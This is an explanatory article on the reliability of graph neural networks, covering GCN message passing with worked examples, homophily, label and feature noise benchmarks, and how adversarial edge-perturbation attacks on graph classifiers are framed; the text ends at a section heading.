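# The Reliability of Graph Neural Networks under Noise, Attack and Distribution Shift

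## What is a graph neural network, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. It computes a list of numbers for each node, called its representation, by repeatedly combining the node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and it makes predictions from the result. Much data can be described as a graph, from atoms and bonds in a molecule to accounts and payments in a bank. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve areas of use and notes that the same basic procedure can sort papers by topic using their citations, identify molecules that stop bacteria from growing, and produce worldwide weather forecasts about as good as those of existing numerical systems.

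Most published accuracy figures for these models come from clean data, with test examples that resemble the training examples. Reliability concerns how the models perform when the graph contains errors, comes from a different source or period than the training data, or has been deliberately altered.

### One layer, worked by hand

Two matrices represent a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $N \times N$, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has a row of features for each node. Many tasks also attach a label to each node, usually a class. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) tests its model on the citation network Cora, where the nodes are 2,708 papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features recording its words, and one of seven subject labels. The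 model trains on 20 labels per subject and predicts the others.

The central operation is message passing. Each node collects its neighbours' current numbers, summarises them in a way that ignores their order, and merges the summary with its own numbers. One round of this is a layer, and after $k$ layers a node's representation draws on everything up to $k$ links away. All nodes share the same trained weights, so one model can run on graphs of any size.

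Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard simple version. Its update is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \phi\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of link counts in $\tilde{A}$, $W^{(l)}$ holds the trained weights, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each node, the formula takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, in which the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, where $\tilde{d}_i$ is the number of links at node $i$, including the self-link.

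Take three nodes in a chain, $u$–$v$–$w$, with one feature each: 1, 2 and 6. Counting self-links, $u$ and $w$ have two links and $v$ has three. Set the trained weight to 1; $\phi$ then changes nothing, because all the numbers are positive. One layer gives:

- $u$: $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot 2 = 0.500 + 0.816 = 1.316$
- $v$: $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot 6 = 0.408 + 0.667 + 2.449 = 3.524$
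- $w$: $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 = 0.816 + 3.000 = 3.816$

The values are now closer together. A second layer raises $u$ to 2.097, and exactly 1 of that comes from $w$, although no edge joins $u$ and $w$. Theoretical work often replaces the GCN weights with a plain average, which would give 1.5, 3 and 4 after one layer. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, treat this as a minor difference in normalisation.

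Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the output into class probabilities. On Cora, their model classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a neural network that uses the papers' words but not their citations. Using the citation links raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, which is also a rough measure of how much a model of this kind depends on them.

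### Tasks, settings and the trouble with independence

In a node-level task, the model predicts something about each node, such as the subject of a paper. In a graph-level task, it pools all the node representations into one and predicts something about the whole graph, such as what a molecule does.

Tasks also differ in how much of the test data is available during training. In a transductive setting, the graph used for training already includes the test nodes, with their features and links but without their labels. In an inductive setting, the test nodes, or whole test graphs, appear only after training. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, describe the usual pairings, in which classifying papers in a citation database is transductive and node-level, and classifying drug molecules by function is inductive and graph-level. Node-level tasks can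 also be inductive. Hamilton and colleagues trained a node-level model and then applied it to Reddit posts and entire protein-interaction networks that were absent from training.

Standard learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A collection of separate molecules can come close to meeting this assumption, but the nodes of a single graph can't, because each prediction uses other nodes as input. Cora's 2,708 papers amount to one sample of a citation network, not 2,708 independent samples, and a random split into training and test papers leaves citations between the two groups. A good score on such a split is evidence about that network, and only indirectly about other networks.

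This dependence also matters for security. To make an image classifier misclassify one photograph at test time, an attacker has to change that photograph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, point out that an attacker on a graph can instead change something near the target. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to alter the prediction for another account he doesn't control. They did not think the net effect was obvious in advance, because pooling evidence from many nodes might steady a prediction, but the effects of one manipulation might also spread through the graph.

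They also saw that the transductive setting blurs the distinction security researchers make between evasion, which alters the data after training, and poisoning, which alters the data before training. If the test nodes take part in training, tampering with them also changes the training data, so the realistic test is to retrain the model on the altered graph.

### Homophily, and a graph simple enough to calculate with

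Averaging over neighbours helps most when neighbours are alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, and Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, measure it as

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges joining two nodes of the same class}}{\text{number of edges}}$$

Papers tend to cite papers in their own field, and the citation graph Cora has $h = 0.81$. The opposite pattern, heterophily, appears in dating networks and in online purchasing networks, where fraudsters link to accomplices more than to other fraudsters. Texas, a small benchmark graph of university web pages, has $h = 0.11$.

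Zhu and colleagues measured how homophily affects accuracy by generating Cora-like graphs at chosen levels of $h$. With $h = 0.7$, a GCN reached 84.5% and a network that ignores the graph reached 71.7%. With $h = 0.1$, the GCN fell to 37.1%, while the network that ignores the graph scored 74.9%. Low homophily doesn't hurt every GNN this much. GraphSAGE, the model of Hamilton and colleagues, scored 72.9% on the same low-homophily graphs because it keeps a node's own numbers separate from its neighbours' summary, whereas the GCN mixes them.

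A single value of $h$ needs some care. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives the usual convention, under which 0.5 and above counts as homophilous. But in a graph with ten equal classes and random links, $h$ would be about 0.1, and with two equal classes about 0.5, so the same figure can mean different things. *Graph Neural Convection-Diffusion with Heterophily* (2023) therefore uses an adjusted ratio, due to Platonov and colleagues, that subtracts the level expected by chance:

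$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - c}{1 - c}, \qquad c = \sum_k \left(\frac{D_k}{2|E|}\right)^2$$

where $D_k$ is the total number of links at nodes of class $k$ and $|E|$ is the number of edges. In the chain $u$–$v$–$w$, suppose $u$ and $v$ share a class and $w$ does not. One edge of the two joins like with like, so $h = 0.5$. Chance alone would give $c = (3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.625$, and the adjusted ratio is $-0.33$: slightly heterophilous, despite sitting on the conventional cut-off. The same chain shows how much one average can hide. All of $u$'s links are to its own class, half of $v$'s are, and none of $w$'s. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls this per-node fraction local homophily and reports that it varies widely within many real graphs.

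Theorists do exact calculations on a random graph called the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* (2024) credits to Deshpande and colleagues in 2018. In its simplest form, each node belongs to one of two equally likely classes. The node's feature is $+r$ or $-r$, depending on the class, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each pair of nodes is linked with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't, so the expected homophily is $h = p/(p+q)$.

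Now replace a node's feature with the average over its $d$ neighbours. For a node of the positive class, each neighbour has mean $+r$ with probability $h$ and $-r$ with probability $1-h$. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, writes out the result:

$$\text{mean} = (2h-1)\,r, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{4h(1-h)\,r^2 + \sigma^2}{d}$$

So averaging shrinks the signal by the factor $2h-1$, and it also shrinks the noise, more so when a node has many neighbours. The term $4h(1-h)r^2$ comes from not knowing the neighbours' classes. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, found the same trade-off, but wrote the shrinkage of the signal as $(p-q)/(p+q)$. They proved that, on graphs that are neither too sparse nor too mixed, averaging lets a linear classifier separate classes whose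 means are only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ times as far apart as they would need to be without averaging, where $D$ is the expected number of neighbours.

For example, let $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, with 100 nodes in each class, $p = 0.16$ and $q = 0.04$. Then $h = 0.8$ and a typical node has about 20 neighbours. Guessing the class from the sign of a node's own feature is wrong about 31% of the time. Averaging reduces the mean from 1 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 2 to 0.48, so the error falls to about 11%.

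When the features are clean ($\sigma = 0.5$) and the links are nearly uninformative ($p = 0.11$, $q = 0.09$, so $h = 0.55$), averaging over neighbours instead raises the error from about 2% to 34%. Baranwal and colleagues warn of this case. The formulas assume many neighbours and a linear model, and real features are rarely Gaussian, so the CSBM is more useful for explaining why an effect occurs than for predicting its size.

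### Three threats

*Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning* (Li, Wu et al., 2022) groups the threats to a GNN into inherent noise, distribution shift and adversarial attack, and gives a formula for each.

Inherent noise means errors that nobody intended. The model trains on $(A + \epsilon_a,\; X + \epsilon_x,\; Y + \epsilon_y)$, where $Y$ holds the labels and the $\epsilon$ terms are errors in the links, features and labels. For example, experiments on protein interactions record false links, people enter made-up details in their profiles, and annotators mislabel nodes.

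Distribution shift means that the graphs and labels in the training data follow a different distribution from those the model is later used on, so $P_{\text{train}}(G, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(G, Y)$. For example, new drug candidates may be built on molecular cores that were missing from the training set, and financial networks change over time. The shift is called covariate shift if the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels does not, and concept shift if the rule itself changes.

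An adversarial attack is a search for the altered graph $\hat{G}$, close to the true graph $G$, that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\max_{\hat{G} \approx G} \mathcal{L}(\hat{G}, Y)$$

Much depends on what $\approx$ means. Zügner and colleagues define it by a perturbation budget, a cap on the total number of edges and features that the attacker may change.

According to Li and colleagues, noise and distribution shift arise when the data is created, and attacks come afterward. Across the whole process, from data collection to use, the threats enter as follows.

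| Stage | What can go wrong | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Recording nodes, links and features | Missing or false links, wrong details | Inherent noise |
| Labelling | Annotators make mistakes | Inherent noise |
| Choosing the training data | The sample covers one laboratory, region or period | Distribution shift |
| Before training | Someone plants false links or accounts | Attack (poisoning) |
| In use | Someone alters the graph around a target | Attack (evasion) |
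| In use | The world changes after training | Distribution shift |

The categories overlap in practice, since a false edge looks the same whether a faulty instrument or a fraudster added it. But an attacker looks for the most damaging place to add one, while accidental errors can fall anywhere, so robustness to random errors is only weak evidence of robustness to attack. Li and colleagues also distinguish noise, which they call irreducible, from the other threats, which they say can be reduced with more varied data. That seems right for inherently ambiguous labels, but less so for a measurement that a laboratory could repeat.

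Good performance against one threat is weak evidence of good performance against the others. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) varied label noise and distribution shift separately on synthetic graphs. The models tolerated moderate label noise up to a threshold and collapsed under extreme shift, whatever their capacity. The study tested only a baseline and one severe shift, so it can't show where between them the collapse begins.

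A model's robustness also depends on the graphs it is used on. *GraphUniverse* (2025) tested models tuned on one family of synthetic graphs on other families, with homophily shifted by 0.1, average degree by 4 or graph size by 200 nodes. How well a model held up depended on the combination of its architecture and the properties of the graphs. A claim that a GNN is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the graphs, the threat and the size of the change.

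### Where reliability sits, and how the subject grew

Reliability is one part of a wider research area called trustworthy graph learning. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists it alongside accuracy, explainability (whether people can understand why the model made a prediction) and privacy. Other surveys add fairness between groups of people. Surveys also group these topics differently. For example, *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (Ju, Yi and colleagues, 2024) groups noise and out-of-distribution data with privacy and class imbalance, where one class, such as fraud, is very rare.

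Neural networks for graphs go back to 2005, but the study of their reliability effectively began in 2018 with two papers on attacks. In May, Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack, a method for finding small changes that make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. In June, Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that adds and deletes edges. Earlier researchers had studied related problems, including noise in graph clustering, but none had attacked neural networks on graphs with node features.

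Research then focused mainly on attacks and defences for several years. Günnemann (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks*, organised a book chapter around adversarial examples, provable guarantees and ways to improve robustness. Li and colleagues, also in 2022, found that earlier surveys had mostly covered attacks, and that only two recent ones dealt with noise or distribution shift.

Work on confidence began at about that time. According to Bahi's calibration paper, the first two graph-specific methods for correcting a model's confidence appeared in 2021 and 2022. Their developers tested both only on data similar to the training data. Bahi's formula for how distribution shift makes a GNN's confidence differ from its accuracy dates from July 2026.

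## Why does an error in one part of a graph change predictions elsewhere?

A GNN combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so a wrong value at one node enters the calculation at others. The damage depends mostly on how many correct neighbours dilute the error and on whether it looks like evidence for another class. A standard GNN doesn't use labels when it makes a prediction, but a wrong label can still affect other nodes because training uses labels to set weights that all nodes share.

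### One bad neighbour

Suppose that node $v$ has two neighbours, that all three nodes have the single feature 1, and that the model takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours. The average at $v$ is 1. Now add one false neighbour with feature $-4$:

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 4}{4} = -0.25$$

If the sign of the average decides the class, this one edge changes the class of $v$.

Each additional layer carries the error one link further. Suppose $v$ is in a long chain of nodes that all have feature 1. After one layer, the rest of the chain still has the value 1. In the second layer, $v$'s neighbour in the chain averages $v$'s value of $-0.25$ with two 1s and gets 0.583. In the third, the node after that gets 0.861. In this example the error shrinks by a factor of three with each link, because every node in the chain averages three values.

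With $k$ layers, a wrong feature reaches nodes up to $k$ links away. A false edge reaches nodes up to $k-1$ links from either end under plain averaging, and up to $k$ links in a GCN, because a GCN's weights also depend on how many links each neighbour has. If every node has 20 neighbours, two layers can spread an error to about 400 nodes, although each receives only a small share of it.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, describe false edges as extra data points in the average, which makes this an old problem in statistics. Statisticians measure the resistance of an average to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far:

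$$\epsilon^*(t, X) = \min_{1 \le m \le n} \left\{ \frac{m}{n} : \sup_{\tilde{X}} \lVert t(X) - t(\tilde{X}) \rVert = \infty \right\}$$

Here $t$ is the aggregation function, $X$ holds its $n$ inputs, and $\tilde{X}$ is any version of $X$ with $m$ inputs replaced. Changing one input can move a mean or a sum by any amount, so the breakdown point of the mean is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. In the example, the median of $-4, 1, 1, 1$ is still 1. Geisler and colleagues proved that their Soft Medoid, a smooth function related to the median and designed as a defence, has a breakdown point of one half. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) gives the same value for a similar function, the Soft Median.

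The average can be pushed arbitrarily far only in the worst case. Someone who adds a link between existing nodes can only bring in features that some node already has, and Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that this limits real attacks. But the distortion can still be large. In one attacked neighbourhood they plotted, outliers made up about a quarter of the inputs and pushed the average outside the region spanned by the genuine neighbours.

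### Why nodes with few links are fragile

If $v$ has 20 true neighbours instead of two, one false neighbour with feature $-4$ moves the average from 1 to $17/22$, or about 0.77, and the class stays the same. It would take six such neighbours to make the average negative. The median is again 1.

With $d$ true neighbours and one false neighbour of value $x$, the average is

$$\frac{d + 1 + x}{d + 2}$$

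This is negative when $x < -(d+1)$. A node with two true neighbours therefore changes class once the false value falls below $-3$, while a node with 20 changes only below $-21$. Most nodes in the standard citation graphs are closer to the first case, since papers in Cora average about four links.

A node's own features offer some protection if the model gives them a fixed share of the result. Suppose half the weight goes to $v$ itself and half to the average of its neighbours. In the three-node example, the false edge leaves $v$ at $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot (-2/3) \approx 0.17$, which is still positive. GraphSAGE, which also keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, does comparatively well under several kinds of noise described below.

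### Which false edges do most harm

The false neighbour in the example did damage because it looked like the other class; one with feature 1 would have changed nothing. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier explanations for the fragility of GNNs, the weighted mean and the loss of homophily under attack. The two are connected because a single outlier can shift a mean, and in a homophilous graph a node from another class is usually the outlier.

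*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified model with two linear averaging layers, assuming that features indicate the class and that nearby nodes all have the same number of links. It proves that in a homophilous graph, changing a single link raises the model's loss on a target node only if the change adds a link to a different class or removes a link to the same class. Changes to the target's own links also do more harm than changes further away. However, some changes that lower homophily do no damage.

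In heterophilous graphs the result depends on degree. After one layer of averaging, a node with few links mostly carries its own features, while a node with many links mostly carries its neighbours' features, and under heterophily most of those neighbours belong to other classes. A link to a well-connected node of the same class can therefore bring in mostly features from other classes. For example, with five classes and a target that has 20 neighbours, the theorem implies that harmful changes start to raise homophily only if the other node has at least six neighbours and fewer than about 2% of links join nodes of the same class. If the other node has 50 neighbours, the 2% limit rises to about 15%.

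Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on five real graphs with Nettack, allowing one edge change for each of 180 targets per graph. They counted the attacks that succeeded against nodes a GCN had classified correctly, and checked whether each one increased heterophily.

| Graph | Classes | Homophily $h$ | Successful attacks | Increased heterophily, by true class | Increased heterophily, by predicted class |
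|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.80 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 121 | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 (social network) | 2 | 0.53 | 112 | 50% | 100% |
| Snap (patents) | 5 | 0.13 | 51 | 65% | 100% |

All but one of the 587 successful attacks added an edge. On the three homophilous graphs, every successful attack worked as the theorem predicts. On the other two graphs, a third to a half of the attacks don't fit the simple claim that links between unlike classes cause the harm. The claim does hold if "unlike" refers to the classes that the GCN predicts for the nodes rather than their true classes, because the attacker often used nodes that the GCN had already misclassified.

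That defence of the theorem is weaker than it looks. Nettack chooses its changes using a GCN-like model, so some agreement with a GCN's predictions is expected anyway. Almost all the nodes it linked to had only one or two links, and none had more than five, so the experiment hardly tested the theorem's claim about well-connected nodes. The evidence for homophilous graphs is much stronger.

### Depth, degree and weight norms

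A short calculation shows what else controls the spread. Let $P$ be the matrix of averaging weights and suppose someone changes the features of node $u$ by $\delta$. After $k$ layers, the output at node $v$ changes by at most

$$(P^k)_{vu}\,\lVert\delta\rVert \prod_{j=1}^{k} \lVert W_j \rVert_2$$

The spectral norm $\lVert W_j \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the trained weights of layer $j$ can stretch any input. The entry $(P^k)_{vu}$ measures how much of node $u$'s input reaches node $v$ after $k$ layers. For one layer of plain averaging, it is $1/(d+1)$ when $u$ is a neighbour of $v$ and $v$ has degree $d$, so a high degree protects $v$ from an error in any one neighbour. The product of the norms can cancel that protection, because large weights magnify the small error that reaches $v$, and each extra layer adds a factor to the product.

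Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, study a related problem for classifying whole graphs: how much worse a model may do under attack on new graphs than on its training graphs. A PAC-Bayesian analysis measures how far the output moves when the trained weights receive small random changes, and a more sensitive model gets a weaker guarantee. For a GCN with $l$ layers, their bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ (a small failure probability here), is

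$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{train}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{l^2 K (B+\epsilon)^2\, \Phi + \ln(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}}\right), \qquad \Phi = \prod_{j} \lVert W_j\rVert_2^2 \,\sum_{j} \frac{\lVert W_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_j\rVert_2^2}$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ is the error rate on new graphs under the worst attack. $R_{\text{train}}$ is the share of the $m$ training graphs on which the correct class does not lead by more than a margin $\gamma$ under attack. $K$ is the number of classes, $B$ is the largest size of a node's features, and $\epsilon$ is the most an attacker can change them. $\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in $W_j$.

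Depth affects $l^2$, the product and the sum. If every layer has spectral norm 2, going from two layers to four makes the main term about 11 times larger. If every layer has norm 1, the term grows by a factor of less than 3. So a deep model with small weights is not necessarily sensitive.

Node degree doesn't appear in the bound because the proof uses only the fact that the GCN's normalised matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 for any graph. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the bound is therefore the same for one false edge as for a complete rewiring. Whether a node is fragile or sturdy depends on the individual entries of $P$, which a norm of the whole matrix doesn't show. The work is also purely theoretical and leaves the constants unspecified, so it identifies what to keep small during training but gives no error rate for a particular model.

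### Accidental errors in features and edges

Most errors in real graphs are accidental, and some are not obvious. In their 2022 survey of trustworthy graph learning, Wu and colleagues count the information lost in converting a node's text into numbers as feature noise. They also treat links that are real but irrelevant to the task as noise. Aggregation passes both kinds of error to neighbouring nodes. At the time, Wu and colleagues knew of no method designed specifically to clean noisy features.

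The CSBM gives an idea of how large these effects are. In the earlier example, with $r = 1$, $\sigma = 2$, $h = 0.8$ and 20 neighbours, averaging over the neighbours gave an error of about 11%. The same formulas, with the average treated as normally distributed, give the following results.

| Change around the node | Classification error |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Feature noise $\sigma$ rises from 2 to 3 | 19% |
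| 5 of the 20 links go missing at random | 14% |
| 5 false links to random nodes | 13% |
| 5 false links to nodes of the other class | 25% |

Averaging partly cancels random feature errors, so the error rises to 19%, compared with 37% using the node's own feature alone. Missing links leave fewer values to average. Random false links do little harm here because half of them join nodes of the same class. Five links that all lead to the other class add about five times as much error as five random ones. These calculations assume an idealised graph, but they indicate how much more harm deliberate errors can do than accidental ones.

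### Wrong labels

Researchers have measured label noise much more systematically. *NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain GCN with 17 methods for handling wrong labels, ten designed for graphs and seven from other areas of machine learning, on eight datasets with ten runs each. The team corrupted the training and validation labels and kept the test labels clean. Under uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class. Under pair noise, it is always one fixed partner of the true class. The plain GCN's accuracy on Cora fell as follows.

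| Share of labels wrong | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 80.7% | 78.6% | 75.9% | 71.1% | 67.9% | 54.4% |
| Pair noise | 80.7% | 76.4% | 73.1% | 65.4% | 54.0% | 44.2% |

Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, worked out what noise does to the mix of labels around a node. Let $l_i$ be the fraction of a node's neighbours in class $i$, out of $K$ classes. If uniform noise corrupts a fraction $p$ of labels, the expected fraction becomes

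$$l_i\left(1 - \frac{pK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{p}{K-1}$$

With seven classes and 30% uniform label noise, a neighbourhood that is 80% class A and 20% class B becomes 57% A, 18% B and 5% each of the other five. Class A still leads clearly. Pair noise that turns A into B gives 56% A and 38% B, which is much closer to a tie, because every mislabelled A node becomes B instead of being spread across the other six classes. Both kinds of noise make the label mix more even here, but Kumar and Hemachandra show that the mix can become more uneven when error rates differ between nodes or classes.

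Wrong labels also do the most damage nearby. Linked nodes have similar representations because they average over overlapping neighbourhoods, so when training fits a wrong label at one node, it also pulls the predictions for its neighbours towards that label. Wang and colleagues measured this under 30% uniform noise. On Cora, the GCN correctly classified 81% of unlabelled nodes that had a correctly labelled neighbour, 72% of those with no labelled neighbour, and 52% of those with a wrongly labelled neighbour. The differences were smaller on Amazon Photos, at 92%, 90% and 87%, because products there have about 31 links on average, compared with four on Cora, and the other neighbours again dilute the error.

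Real annotators mislabel items that are easy to confuse, so their errors rarely follow the uniform or pair patterns. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, imitated this by asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label nodes from their text. For example, it put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". For comparison, they applied five artificial kinds of noise at the same rate. On History, a graph of books with 32% of labels wrong, GraphSAGE scored 83.2% with clean labels, 82.4% with uniform noise, 78.8% with pair noise and 66.5% with the language model's errors. On the citation graph Cora-ML, pair noise did the most harm, with a score of 66.5% compared with 70.3% for the language model's errors.

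The usual tests with uniform noise can therefore greatly overestimate reliability. However, the benchmark contains no human errors, so it can't be used to check how closely GPT-4o-mini's mistakes match those of human annotators.

*From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* studies graphs with numerical labels. Its training graph has 500 artificial nodes, each linked to the five with the most similar features, and random amounts are added to a chosen share of the labels as noise. With the strongest noise, the mean squared error of a small GCN rose from 3.49 with clean labels to 3.65 when 30% of labels were noisy, then to 4.69 at 40%, 5.02 at 50% and 5.23 at 60%. These figures show a gradual decline in performance, with the largest step between 30% and 40%, although the abstract describes a sharp decline around 50%. The results also varied between runs by more than 1 in either direction.

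In the same study, an extreme shift in the features multiplied the error of four models by 48 to 316. This doesn't establish that label noise is generally less of a problem, because the features moved by five standard deviations, while the label errors averaged zero and so tended to cancel out.

### When remedies for wrong labels help

Wang and colleagues found that most general methods for noisy labels scored about the same as the plain GCN, and some scored worse. Several of these methods try to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as another, but a graph with few labels gives them too little data, so their estimates end up close to no noise. Even with clean labels, co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, reached only 75.1% on Cora, compared with 80.7% for the GCN. Two loss functions that reduce overfitting to wrong labels gave small gains on most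 datasets.

Methods that add links can limit the spread of errors on sparse graphs. NRGNN, for example, connects unlabelled nodes to labelled ones so that each prediction uses more evidence. On Cora, it correctly classified 79% of the nodes next to a wrong label, up from the GCN's 52%. On the denser Amazon Photos, it was worse than the GCN for every group of nodes, including those next to wrong labels (82% against 87%). Running time can also be a problem. RNCGLN, which also reduced the spread on Cora, took nearly 3,000 times as long as a GCN on the co-author network DBLP.

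Another approach is to find and remove wrong labels. Kumar and Hemachandra's method, LENS, flags a node's label if it makes the mix of labels around the node's neighbours more even. With 40% uniform noise on Cora, one version flagged 954 of the 1,050 wrong labels, but also 599 of the 1,658 correct ones. Most false alarms came from nodes on the border between classes, where mixed neighbourhoods are normal, so LENS applies a further check before it discards a label.

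LENS helps more as the noise increases. On Cora, it improved on the GCN by less than one percentage point at 10% uniform noise and by nearly nine points at 40% pair noise (71.9% against 63.1%). In the same comparison at 20% uniform noise, the GCN scored 85.2%, while eight older remedies, including NRGNN, scored between 67.9% and 82.2%. An ordinary GCN may be the better choice when errors are mild and scattered.

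Wrong labels are harder to handle in heterophilous graphs. In NoisyGL, none of the graph-specific methods beat the GCN on the strongly heterophilous network Flickr. Many remedies treat disagreement with the neighbours as a sign of a wrong label, but Kim and colleagues found that the wrongly labelled nodes in the heterophilous web graph Washington agreed with their neighbours *more* than the other nodes did. LENS improved results on two heterophilous graphs, though on one, Amazon Ratings, the gain disappeared at 40% pair noise. Kumar and Hemachandra expect LENS to perform poorly wherever classes lack a typical neighbourhood.

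Kim and colleagues compared 23 methods on ten datasets under the language model's errors. Plain GraphSAGE, with no remedy, had the highest average at 59.7%, compared with 51.6% for the GCN. On homophilous graphs, the best remedy was CLNode, which accounts for each example's difficulty. It reached 62.9%, compared with 60.5% for the GCN. On heterophilous graphs, RNCGLN did best, with 60.9% compared with the GCN's 38.2%, but it ran out of memory on four larger graphs. The general and graph-specific remedies mostly used a GCN as their base, so some of their poor results on heterophilous graphs are due to the GCN rather than the remedies. A fairer test would add the same remedies to GraphSAGE.

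Rankings also change between studies. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026), a new method reached 87.4% on one dataset with 20% of labels wrong, ahead of RTGNN at 86.7% and the GCN at 80.3%. RTGNN beat the GCN by more than six points there, but trailed it by five in Kumar and Hemachandra's comparison on Cora at the same noise rate. Anyone choosing a remedy needs to test it on their own graph, against an ordinary GNN that suits that graph.

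## How are damaging changes to a graph found?

Random false links do little harm to most nodes, so finding out how badly a model can fail means searching for the few links that matter. For a model $f$ with trained weights $\theta$, the search is an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\hat{A}\,:\,\lVert \hat{A}-A\rVert_0 \le \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat{A}, X),\, Y\big)$$

Here $\lVert \hat{A}-A\rVert_0$ is the number of edges that differ between the altered graph and the original, and $\Delta$ is the perturbation budget. The weights stay fixed, so this is the evasion version. In the poisoning version, the model trains on the altered graph:

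$$\max_{\hat{A}\,:\,\lVert \hat{A}-A\rVert_0 \le \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{A}, X),\, Y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{A}, X)\big)$$

Searching for a damaging graph is a two-level optimisation problem, because training happens inside the search. Each candidate graph leads to its own weights, so judging even one candidate exactly requires a full training run.

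Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker could add or remove an edge at any of them. A budget of five edges allows more than $10^{30}$ combinations, too many to test one by one. Gradient descent, the usual tool for large problems, doesn't apply directly because it works by small adjustments, and an edge is either present or absent. Each of the main attack methods uses a different approximation to get around these obstacles.

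### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, its weights and the data. In a grey-box attack, they have the graph and the training labels but not the model, so they train a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that changes that damage its predictions also damage the real model's. In a black-box attack, they have neither the weights nor the labels. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) also doesn't count an attack as black-box if it needs the training labels. Outsiders rarely have white-box access, but a model's owner does and can use white-box attacks to test for the worst case.

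A local attack targets one node, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole test set with one shared budget. A local attack can be direct, changing the target's own links or features, or it can change other nodes instead, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack.

The attacker can change edges or features, or add nodes. Adding nodes suits someone who can open new accounts but can't edit other people's connections. *PEANUT* (2026), which presents a node-adding attack, notes that most work on structural attacks concerns node classification, so much less is known about attacks on predictions for whole graphs.

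Changing edges usually does more damage than changing features. An altered graph that changes the model's predictions may not look plausible, and its old labels may no longer be correct.

### Greedy search on a simplified model

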